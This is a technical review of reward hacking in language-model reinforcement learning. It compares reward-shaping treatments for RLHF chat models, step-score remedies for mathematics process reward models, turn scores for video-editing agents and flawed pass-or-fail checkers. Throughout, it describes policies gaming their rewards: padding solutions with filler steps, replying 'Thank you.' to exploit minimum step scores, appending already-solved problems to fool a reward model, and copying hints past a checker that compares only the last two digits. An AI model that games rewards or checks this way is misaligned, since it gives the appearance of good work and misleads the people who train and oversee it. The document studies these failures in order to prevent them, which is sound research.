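The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate at the end of training and at the checkpoint that did best on the test prompts. Response length and the MT-Bench score are from the end of training.

| Treatment | What it does | Final win rate | Win rate at best checkpoint | Length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | – | 899 | 4.56 |
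| Untreated | Trains on the raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% | 69.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Regularised reward model | Penalises large scores when fitting the reward model | 0.0% | 69.4% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Standardising | Subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
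| Moving clip range | Limits scores to the running mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0.0% | 70.6% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Min-max | Rescales by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile of reference scores) | 47.6% | 72.2% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid (Preference as Reward) | Average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 69.4% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The untreated policy eventually lost almost every comparison with the model it started from. When asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, it produced ornate nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. A Llama3-8B policy trained the same way answered a question about ethical leadership with a jumble of data-protection jargon.

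The treatments that change the reward model had mixed results. WARM, which trains several reward models with different learning rates and random seeds and merges them into one, still beat the base policy at the end. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks response length and one that is uncorrelated with it, and uses only the second for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that this gave better responses at a given length than subtracting a length penalty from the score. In this comparison, however, the ODIN policy wrote the longest responses of all, possibly because an output that is uncorrelated with length on the preference data can still be correlated with it on very different responses.

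*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* reports in its abstract that the sigmoid leads by at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval. But in these results it leads min-max by only 3.8 points with the length correction and 4.4 without it.

### Why the moving clip range failed and a ceiling of 5 helped

The clipped policy did as badly as the untreated one. In a separate test, however, Fu and colleagues capped scores at 5, which substantially reduced reward hacking. They compared this cap with other runs only by their training curves, so it has no benchmark result to include in the table.

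The training curves suggest why a ceiling of 5 was low enough. In the untreated, standardised, clipped and log-sigmoid runs, reward hacking began once the average proxy reward reached about 6, and a ceiling of 5 removes the reward for going that high. This threshold resembles the point Moskovitz and colleagues measured, at which a proxy score stops being informative.

The limits of the clip range followed the running mean, so they probably rose along with the exploited scores. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the upper limit is 7.5 by the time the mean reaches 6, and the policy receives full reward for scores well inside the unreliable region. This explanation is an inference from Fu and colleagues' formula, not one they offer. A run with the range frozen at its early values would test it.

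The ceiling's success also depended on knowing that 5 was low enough for this reward model, which engineers may not know in advance. The evidence for it came from runs that had already gone wrong. The reference scores set the sigmoid's position, and they require no measurement of true quality.

### Why dividing by the range worked better than dividing by the spread

Min-max scaling and standardising are both linear at any given moment, because each subtracts one number from the score and divides by another. Neither flattens high scores, yet one policy finished at 67.0% and the other at 0.03%.

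The size of the divisor may explain the difference. In the KL-penalised objective, dividing every score by D has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the penalty weight by D, and subtracting a constant has no effect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 and have ranged from −8 to 12 during the run. Standardising divides by 2, which is like raising the penalty weight from 0.005 to 0.01. Min-max scaling divides by 20, which is like raising it to 0.1. If the policy later produces a response that scores above 12, the range widens and the effective penalty grows again.

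This account fits a direct test of the penalty, in which Fu and colleagues raised the KL weight to 0.1 and left the score unchanged. The win rate rose and the proxy reward fell. In earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, a heavier penalty kept responses short but lowered their measure of quality. A heavier penalty is more likely to look good when training with a lighter one collapses completely.

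The sigmoid also strengthens the effective penalty, by an amount that depends on the score. With a single reference, the curve has a slope of 1/4 where the response ties with the reference, so a small improvement there adds a quarter as much reward as it would under the raw score, equivalent to a penalty weight of 0.02. Four points above the reference, the slope is about 0.018, equivalent to a weight of 0.28. The policy can learn quickly at the start, and the effective penalty grows as its score rises.

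The run with a constant but heavier KL penalty, at a weight of 0.1, reached a proxy reward similar to the sigmoid's but had a lower win rate throughout the comparison. This is the experiment's best evidence that the shape of the curve matters and that the sigmoid is more than a heavier KL penalty. However, it rests on one alternative weight. Comparing several weights at equal KL divergence, as in the log-sigmoid's original test, would have been more convincing.

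### How much a steady critic explains

Limiting the spread of rewards is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Standardising gives the critic rewards with a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the reward model's scale, and the moving clip range keeps every reward within one standard deviation of the mean. Both policies still collapsed, which suggests that large, erratic rewards were not the main cause.

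The steadier critic loss is also hard to interpret because squared error depends on the units of the reward. Dividing all rewards by 10 divides the loss by 100, even if the critic's predictions are no more accurate relative to the size of the rewards. Fu and colleagues also normalised the advantages, which prevents a larger reward scale from producing larger policy updates by itself. A steady critic may still help PPO, particularly when a few responses receive enormous scores, but the experiment does not separate this benefit from the effect of a weaker incentive to seek high scores, which explains more of the results in the table.

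### Why the log-sigmoid did worse than in its original test

The log-sigmoid policy did not collapse as the untreated one did. Its MT-Bench score stayed above the base policy's, and its best checkpoint had the highest length-controlled win rate in the table, but it lost much of its quality before the epoch ended. Zihao Wang and colleagues had found log-sigmoid ahead of the raw score at every KL divergence they tested. The two results don't conflict, since log-sigmoid also finished far ahead of the raw score here, but several differences between the studies could explain why it declined.

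The KL penalty here was much weaker than in the original log-sigmoid runs, where the lowest weight for helpfulness was about 0.02, compared with 0.005 here. At 0.005, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response that beats the reference 99% of the time, relative to one that beats it 90% of the time, by nearly 200 million. At the original weight, the factor is about 100. A reward curve that levels off soon enough under one penalty can therefore still leave a strong incentive to increase the reward under a weaker one.

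The log-sigmoid also used a higher reference than the sigmoid. Its reference was the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores, above which it flattens, while the sigmoid's references were ordinary responses from the base policy. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 85th percentile is about 1.6 points above the mean. For a response 4 points above the mean, the log-sigmoid then has a slope of about 0.08, compared with 0.018 for a sigmoid with one average reference, so a small increase in score raises the log-sigmoid reward more than four times as much.

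Below the reference the two curves differ even more, because the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. A response 6 points below its reference gets a reward of about −6, the kind of large value that Fu and colleagues want to keep from the critic. The log-sigmoid meets the condition in their conference abstract, where they asked only for an upper bound, but not the one in the later text, where they ask for a bounded reward.

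The models and judges differed as well. One of the original judges used a definition of a win that favoured the log-sigmoid, whereas DeepSeek-V3 compared responses directly, without that advantage. But the log-sigmoid policies had also won PaLM-2's direct comparisons, so the choice of judge can't be the whole explanation. Running the log-sigmoid with a heavier KL penalty or a lower reference would show which of these differences mattered most.

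### Where the curve should be steep

Fu and colleagues also tried steeper sigmoids, a polynomial approximation and the hyperbolic tangent, which has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. Curves applied to the score minus a reference score gave higher win rates than curves applied to the raw score. One reference per prompt worked about as well as ten, but with no reference the sigmoid did much worse, as the log-sigmoid had in its original test.

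The most informative variant was a delayed curve, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the score minus the reference score. It has the same bounds as the ordinary sigmoid, but its slope at the reference is about 0.0004 instead of 0.25, and it is steepest 3 points higher. A policy trained on it had lower win rates early on and hacked the reward later. Bounding the reward is therefore not enough, because this curve increased the reward least for early improvements and most for moving into higher scores, where the reward model may be less reliable. The result supports the second principle, but the curve both starts slowly and rises abruptly at high scores, so this test can't separate the effects of the two.

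### Other models and training algorithms

In wider experiments with other base models and a second dataset, the benefit of the sigmoid varied. On UltraFeedback, Llama3-8B trained with the sigmoid kept a high win rate for the full epoch, as did Gemma2-2B on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. On the same dialogue data, Llama3-8B stayed above a 60% win rate from 10,000 to 30,000 training steps and then began to hack the reward. The sigmoid did not clearly help Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base.

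The sigmoid had only a weak effect under GRPO. Fu and colleagues point out that standardising and min-max leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, because GRPO already normalises the scores in each group. The training curves for these methods were much like the curve for the raw score. This agrees with the idea that min-max helped PPO by shrinking the score relative to the KL penalty, since GRPO's normalisation removes any such change of scale. The sigmoid does change the advantages, and it did slightly better before performance declined.

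Under GRPO, the win rate fell late in training, but the proxy reward fell with it, so Fu and colleagues do not count the decline as reward hacking. An engineer watching the proxy reward would at least have seen that something was wrong. Fu and colleagues attribute this behaviour to GRPO's normalisation, but GRPO also has no critic, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either feature.

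DPO produced strong results. It trains directly on the comparisons, so there is no score to shape. Fu and colleagues point out that shaping would also have no effect in an online version, where the policy writes two responses and the reward model picks the better one for training, because any curve that always rises with the score leaves the winner the same. DPO is thus a serious alternative to repairing the reward for PPO if an engineer has a good set of comparisons, although Rafailov and colleagues found that its performance can also peak and then decline.

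Almost all these results depend on DeepSeek-V3's judgement. Two of the researchers, who knew the purpose of the study, also judged 200 examples themselves. With 200 examples, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to confirm that a collapsed policy is worse than a working one, but not that the sigmoid is better than min-max, because that difference is about as large as the standard error.

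### A longer window for stopping

Fu and colleagues state that the sigmoid does not raise peak performance, and that its main benefit is a longer period in which training can safely stop. The best checkpoints in the table support them, with win rates that all lie between 69.0% and 72.2%. The untreated run's best checkpoint, at 70.5%, is slightly ahead of the sigmoid's, but differences this small mean little. For example, the sigmoid's final policy scored 1.4 points higher on AlpacaEval than the checkpoint that had done best on the test prompts.

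The paper attributes the equal peaks to the shaped and original rewards having the same best policy. That holds if training only seeks the single highest-scoring response and there is one reference per prompt. With a KL penalty, the two optimal policies differ because the sigmoid changes the gaps between scores. A simpler explanation is that both runs follow the same reward model through the region where it is accurate, and the sigmoid changes how soon the policy leaves that region.

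Their measurements suggest that the reliable region ends at an estimated win probability of about 0.8. For the reshaped rewards, the reward model's estimate tracked DeepSeek's win rate up to that point. Beyond it, the win rate suddenly dropped, except in the sigmoid run, which kept the estimate down. But the sigmoid reward keeps rising above 0.8. With a KL weight of 0.005, the optimal policy raises the odds of a response with an estimated win probability of 0.99 over one at 0.80 by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. The optimal policy may therefore lie well inside the unreliable region, and the sigmoid run may do well because it approaches that policy slowly and training ends first. The late decline of Llama3-8B on the dialogue data is consistent with this explanation.

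The delay is more useful when no judge is available during training. A language model can easily make the roughly 5,000 judgements needed to score ten checkpoints on 256 prompts in both orders, which lets an engineer pick a checkpoint from the untreated run that matches the sigmoid's final policy. Human raters would be slow and expensive. Without a judge, the engineer has to choose a stopping time in advance, and a bad guess does far less harm with the sigmoid. When Fu and colleagues extended the three best treatments to a second epoch, the min-max and WARM policies deteriorated while the sigmoid policy kept its high win rate.

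The average sigmoid reward might also serve as a warning, since it is the same estimated win probability that became unreliable above 0.8. An engineer could stop training when it crosses that value, without an outside judge. But this threshold comes from comparing these particular reward models with DeepSeek's verdicts, and a reward model with different errors could become unreliable sooner.

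## Step-by-step scores in mathematics and video editing

The chat models in the last two experiments received one score for each response, so a ceiling or a sigmoid on that score limited the policy's total reward. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If training adds up these scores, the total has no limit, even when each score is at most 1, because the policy can always write another step. The Atari agent that stayed on the top rung of a ladder exploited the same weakness.

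Step scores are attractive in mathematics because a final-answer check gives only one pass or fail for a long solution and doesn't show which step went wrong. But the answer check takes almost no compute and is hard to exploit, so a learned step score is worth adding only if it produces a better policy than training with the answer check alone.

### Why extra steps pay

Jiaxuan Gao, Shusheng Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with PPO on mathematics questions with known answers. Each solution earned

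sum of the step scores + 5 if the final answer is correct − KL charge,

where each step score lies between 0 and 1. Six extra steps that score 0.9 add 5.4 to the total, which is more than a correct answer adds.

The labelling method helps explain why useless steps can score well. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations from each step of a sample solution, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. The label therefore measures whether the solution can still succeed, even if the step made no progress. A line such as "Step done." does not prevent later steps from reaching the right answer, so a high score for it can be accurate by this definition.

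In one problem, the trained policy had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Later steps were single words or emojis and scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score raised the total, which reached 146.

After one pass through the training questions, the policy's accuracy on the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, fell from 24.9% to 11.2%. A policy trained for five passes on the answer check alone solved 30.6%. Adding a reward model that scored whole solutions did not change this result, probably because the answer check already supplied that information more accurately.

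Padding can also distort training on correct solutions. *SmartThinker* (2025) points out that summing future step rewards gives longer correct responses a larger advantage simply because they contain more rewarded steps.

Two common remedies for length, penalising each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, did not remove the problem. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues took a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards and padded it with nonsense steps in one test, copies of a middle step in a second, and copies of the last sentence in a third. With the step penalty, the padded versions still scored higher than the original in the first two tests. In the third, the padded version scored higher under either remedy once it contained enough copies. Averaging does not prevent padding because any filler that scores above the current average raises it.

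### Clip and Delta

Their first remedy, Clip, replaces the score r of each step with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a chosen threshold. A step at or above the threshold earns nothing and a step below it loses reward, so no extra step can raise the total.

The second remedy, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score:

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
- rₖ for the second-to-last step
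- 0 for the last step, which the answer check already covers.

When these rewards are added up, every score except the first cancels, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. Engineers can also combine the two remedies by clipping the scores and then taking differences.

The following example uses invented scores for a five-step solution with a weak third step, and a threshold of 0.7.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
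|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose the policy inserts ten filler steps before the last one. If each scores 0.2, the raw total rises from 3.8 to 5.8, and if each scores 0.9, it rises to 12.8. Under Clip, the low-scoring filler lowers the total from −0.2 to −5.2, and the high-scoring filler doesn't change it. In both cases, the total stays at 0.9 under Delta and at 0 under the combination.

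PPO evaluates each step by the sum of the rewards from that step onward. With Delta, this sum depends only on the step's own score and the final answer, so the scores of later steps have no effect. Some individual rewards still look odd. Step 2, for example, earns 0.3 because the step after it is bad, but the rewards from step 2 onward add up to 0.8, which is step 2's own score.

By the same calculation, Delta leaves a small incentive to pad. After step 4, the policy can finish and receive no further step reward, or first write a filler step that scores 0.9. The filler lowers step 4's reward by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. But step 4 is already written, and the rewards from the filler onward add up to 0.9, so PPO favours adding the filler over finishing. This incentive never exceeds 1, however many steps follow, while a solution that never reaches its answer loses 5. Clipping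 first removes the incentive, because no filler can then score above zero.

### A small gain over checking answers

Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues compared the remedies on MATH. The table gives accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token (greedy) and when it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
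| Answer check alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With standardised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| With standardised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Standardising the step scores delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, as in the chat-model comparison. This is probably because a filler step with an above-average score still adds to the total.

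Clip and Delta both prevented the collapse, but they improved very little on the answer check alone. Clip by itself had slightly lower greedy accuracy than the answer check, while Clip and Delta together gained 0.86 percentage points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems. With the answer check as the only reward, varying the number of questions and solutions in each training batch changed greedy accuracy by up to 1.7 points.

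The results on five other models are similar. Compared with the answer check alone, the combination changed greedy accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.7 points. Sampled accuracy rose on all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, so the step scores probably helped. Still, leaving them out would have reduced accuracy only slightly and avoided the risk of a collapse.

### Later rewards built on penalties and differences

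Some later systems also use step rewards that are never positive. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language-model judge checks whether an agent follows good working habits, such as fixing and retrying after an error. An agent could satisfy this check by running the same test command several times. The system therefore adds a reward of −1 for steps that match known tricks and 0 for all others, so the agent cannot gain from this added reward by repeating harmless steps.

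*SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards software agents according to how much a measure of progress changes at each step. Reading the same file again earns nothing, and an agent that breaks working code loses reward before it can earn any for the repair.

However, rewarding each step by the change in measured progress can lose much of the detailed feedback that motivated step scores. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) found that when a correct conclusion depends on several steps together, the measure often stays flat and most steps earn zero. The paper's method compensates by passing part of a later reward back to earlier steps.

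Clipping the differences can also undo the cancellation. Suppose no step can gain or lose more than 0.3. An agent that breaks something worth 0.8 in one step loses only 0.3, then gains 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 by repairing it in three steps, for a net gain of 0.5. *SWE-MILE* also clips its differences, but with separate limits for gains and losses. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for this exploit in an agent trained on clipped differences. Cycles of breaking and repairing appeared in between 0.6% and 2.3% of runs, with no upward trend, so the agent did not learn to use the loophole. The next section describes another policy that did exploit a telescoping reward.

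### Valuing a solution by its worst step

When engineers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step, because one wrong step can ruin an argument. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should do the same instead of summing the step scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls the flaw in summing a credit assignment bias, because a few high-scoring steps can make up for wrong ones.

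Cheng and colleagues call their method PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and every step after it receives zero. To produce these returns without rewriting the training code, they multiply each step's score rᵢ by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(−rⱼ / T) over all steps).

The weights add up to 1, and a small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With the five scores above and T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the weak third step gets 82% of the weight. The weighted scores add up to 0.55, close to the lowest score, 0.5. Adding ten filler steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum to only 0.59.

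To test the method, Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public collection of solution steps that people had marked as right or wrong. They then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions per problem in each batch.

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, even with an added answer check. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. When the reward was the minimum step score instead, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps and reached a given accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps that answer-checking needed.

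| Model | Before training | Answer check alone | Minimum of step scores alone | Minimum, plus answers for a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

These figures come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they leave out any later decline. In the run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, exploitation began by step 270, with the proxy reward rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone and conclude that the minimum delays reward hacking but cannot prevent it.

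The 53.3% in the last column also depends heavily on one small test. The policy beat answer-checking by 5 points on average, and 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, where it solved 33 of the 40 problems, compared with 24 for answer-checking. The other two models also showed gains, though smaller ones.

### Three ways to exploit the step scores

The first exploit came from summing the step scores. The reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to steps that carried it out wrongly, so summing made planning more likely and calculation less likely. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven steps under separate headings, discussing which identities to use without calculating anything.

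The second exploit was to write the whole solution as a single step. It arose when Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each step's score, using the average step score of the other solutions to the same problem. If that baseline is 0.1, a solution whose scores total 0.5 keeps 0.4 when it has one step but nothing when it has five. The code started a new step at every blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. Setting the baseline per token instead, and scaling it by the maximum response length, removed this incentive.

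When the reward was the minimum step score and answers weren't checked, policies eventually learned the third exploit, writing almost nothing. They replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. The reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without using any later text, so a harmless opening gets a high score. Unlike a sum of positive scores, which grows with every step, the minimum can only fall or stay the same when a step is added, so it rewards leaving out any step that might be wrong.

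*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reversal in one set of experiments. Its reward model writes out its reasoning about each step, judges the step, and then judges the whole solution. When 40% of the reward came from the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many small ones. If one step out of four is wrong, 75% of the steps are correct, but splitting the three correct steps into nine raises that share to 90%. When a different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put everything into one step.

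### Mixing learned scores with checked answers

For the mixed runs, Cheng and colleagues kept known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems. On those, a solution earned an extra point for a correct final answer. On the rest, the policy learned only from the minimum of the step scores. Training was about as stable as when every problem had a known answer. A reply of "Thank you." gets a good step score but never matches a known answer, so even occasional checks discourage it.

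The mixture failed when the step scores had too much weight. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the step scores doubled, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first warning sign. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the correct answer. These passed the answer check, and the reward model did not give them lower scores because its training data contained no such repetition. Giving these solutions zero reward did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

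Other methods that combine step scores with an answer check apply the answer check first. CAPO, described by Pan and colleagues, gives every token of a solution the reward for the final answer. A language model then identifies wrong steps, and the tokens in those steps lose some of that reward. Like Clip, CAPO can only subtract, so extra steps do not increase the reward.

A reward model's verdict can also replace the answer check. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using their reward model's final verdict, a single yes or no for each solution, as the reward. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on the answer check. The reward model's step judgements affected the reward only through the verdict, so the policy could not raise its reward by inflating a total of step scores.

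But even this reward needed strict format rules. Without them, the policy ended its response with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model scored the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. Requiring a single marked answer with nothing after it prevented this.

### Too much checking in video editing

Adding up scores is not the only way that step rewards can lead a policy to do too much. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers over many turns, each of which could include several tool calls. They compared policies on 81 tasks from six films that they had kept out of training. The tasks were of four types:

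- **Content Selection:** choose the right shots from a larger set.
- **Narrative Sequencing:** put shuffled shots in order.
- **Rough Cut:** decide where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** add dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures.

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged every turn as −1, 0 or 1, and training used the average of three judgements. Zhao and colleagues combined this with a score for the finished work using GRPO:

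advantage of a turn = standardised outcome score + λ · standardised turn score.

They standardised each turn's score against the scores for the same turn in other attempts at the task, and did not add later turns' scores to it. Unlike in the mathematics experiments, an extra turn therefore could not increase the reward of earlier turns.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the policy still learned to work for too long. It averaged 82 turns and 166 tool calls per task, compared with 45 turns and 52 tool calls for a policy trained on the outcome score alone. It used up its budget of turns or text before finishing in 44.1% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only policy. The turn scores kept rising during training, while the outcome score fell after update 30.

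The judge's rules may explain this. A turn that uncovered new, relevant information scored 1, while routine file operations scored 0. Looking at more footage could therefore get a higher turn score than saving an answer, even though a task with no saved answer received an outcome score of zero. Each check might deserve its good score, but the policy made too many checks to finish the task.

Zhao and colleagues repaired this by fading out the turn scores. They continued from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20 and reduced λ over the next ten updates:

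λ = 0.5 · (1 − (u − 20) / 10)³,

where u is the number of the update. The weight falls to 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25, and zero at update 30. The last 20 of the 50 updates then used the outcome score alone. Unfinished runs dropped to 6.2%, and the average length to 57 turns.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
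| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome score alone | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Turn scores, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Turn scores, faded out | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

On Content Selection, the fixed-weight policy did worse than the untrained model and barely better than a policy that selected every shot, which would score 0.478. Fading out the turn scores returned performance on the first three task types to roughly the level of outcome-only training. Fading clearly beat that level only on Fine Cut, where the score rose by 45%.

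The outcome-only policy took about 65 turns on Fine Cut, compared with 32 to 38 on the other types. The untrained model's attempts at Fine Cut also had the most even mix of good and bad turns. An outcome score gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so turn scores can add more information when an attempt contains both good and bad turns. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it separately.

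The fade works like early stopping applied only to the learned part of the reward, and it has to be timed. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and they trained each policy only once, so other schedules or random seeds might give different results. The large gain appeared on the one task type whose outcome score came entirely from a language-model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That judge is from the same family as the model that scored the turns, so the two may share preferences that human editors don't have.

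## Bounded and pass-or-fail scores that were still exploited

Adding steps to a solution cannot raise the minimum of its step scores, but policies trained on that minimum still learned to reply "Thank you." Three works from 2026 examine how limited rewards fail, in settings simple enough to identify the cause. They study a pass mark on an accurate score, a pass-or-fail checker that accepts some wrong answers, and a hand-written reward with a fixed maximum.

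When training produces a policy that does the task badly, the cause can be the score or the learning algorithm. The score is the cause if the highest-scoring policy does the task badly, because a better algorithm would only find that policy sooner. If a policy that does the task well would have scored higher than the one training produced, the cause is the algorithm. A score can also rate good and bad outputs equally, in which case the algorithm determines which ones the policy produces.

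### When a pass mark sharpens the signal

Developers often train a language model by sampling responses, keeping those that pass some test, and fine-tuning the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what this procedure achieves. If the imitation is exact, it changes the probability of an action a from π₀(a) to

π₊(a) = π₀(a) · (pass rate of a) / (average pass rate).

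When a policy is trained to imitate only its passing attempts, an action that passes twice as often as the average becomes twice as likely. In a language model, the action is the next token, and its pass rate is the chance that the finished response passes. The result also applies to ordinary reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail reward, because the first small step of this imitation points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm.

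When the test measures exactly what the engineer wants, the update never makes the policy worse, but it may barely improve it. Suppose two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the base policy chooses each half the time. The new policy chooses them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. For a single decision, Russo proves that the relative gain equals

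(standard deviation of the pass rates / average pass rate)².

The ratio in brackets measures how sharply the test discriminates between actions.

Many rewards are graded, and engineers often turn them into pass or fail by choosing a pass mark. Random labels would keep the original aim: if the reward Y lies between 0 and 1, let the output pass with probability Y, so that the expected pass rate equals the expected reward. Russo compares the true improvement from the two methods:

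gain with pass mark / gain with random labels = (discrimination with pass mark / discrimination with random labels) · correlation.

The correlation is between the actions' pass rates under the pass mark and their true average rewards. The pass mark beats random labels if the right-hand side exceeds 1. It makes the policy worse than before if the correlation is negative.

Russo's example has 100 slot-machine arms. Ninety-nine ordinary arms pay 0.5 on average, but most of their payouts are close to 0 or 1. One special arm pays 0.9 on average, and its payouts are usually close to that. The base policy pulls every arm equally often. Moderately high pass marks improve the policy much more than random labels do, but the highest pass marks make it worse.

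The table shows a simplified version in which every ordinary arm has the payout distribution Beta(0.5, 0.5) and the special arm has Russo's, Beta(18, 2). The base policy earns 0.5040 on average.

| Test | Special arm passes | Ordinary arm passes | Average payout after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 90% | 50% | 0.5071 |
| Pass mark 0.3 | 100% | 63% | 0.5063 |
| Pass mark 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 0.5079 |
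| Pass mark 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.5122 |
| Pass mark 0.9 | 58% | 20% | 0.5111 |
| Pass mark 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 0.5040 |
| Pass mark 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.5010 |

A pass mark of 0.3 does little to distinguish the special arm from the ordinary arms, which usually pass too. At 0.8, the gain is 2.6 times as large as with random labels. Above about 0.97, the ordinary arms pass more often than the special arm because they occasionally hit jackpots, while its payouts are steady.

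If the pass mark is below 0.97, repeated updates would always lead the policy to settle on the special arm, so the choice of mark affects only how fast it learns. Above 0.97, the policy would settle on the ordinary arms and earn 0.5 instead of 0.9. The score causes this failure, even though the example contains no measurement errors. In Russo's own version, the ordinary arms also differ in volatility. A high pass mark favours the most volatile of them, which lowers the correlation without raising the average payout.

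The formula holds for any pass-or-fail proxy, including a pass mark on a learned reward model. Raising that mark may sharpen the discrimination, but if the reward model is least reliable at high scores, it also weakens the correlation with true quality. An engineer cannot detect this from the size of the policy change. Russo shows that, with an accurate test, the change measured by the χ² divergence equals the relative gain, so an engineer can estimate the gain without new labels. With a flawed test, the change equals the gain in the pass rate, and quality may have fallen.

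### A checker that compared only the last two digits

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on automatic checks, such as a comparison with a known answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task whose checker accepts some wrong answers. The model receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. If the rule turns 1 into 21 and 2 into 12, the input 122112 becomes 211212212112. An answer is correct only if all 12 digits are right, but the checker compares only the last two.

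Every prompt also contains a hint with the last two digits correct and at least one error in the first ten. For the input above, the hint might be 111111111112. A policy that copies the hint passes the check without solving the problem.

Moya and colleagues first taught Qwen2-0.5B to solve the problems and to copy the hints. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong last digit, which gave the first base policy in the table. The mixture for the second was 40%, 40% and 20%, respectively. GRPO training lasted 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt, and had no KL penalty. The results after GRPO are averages over five runs, measured on new combinations of rules and inputs.

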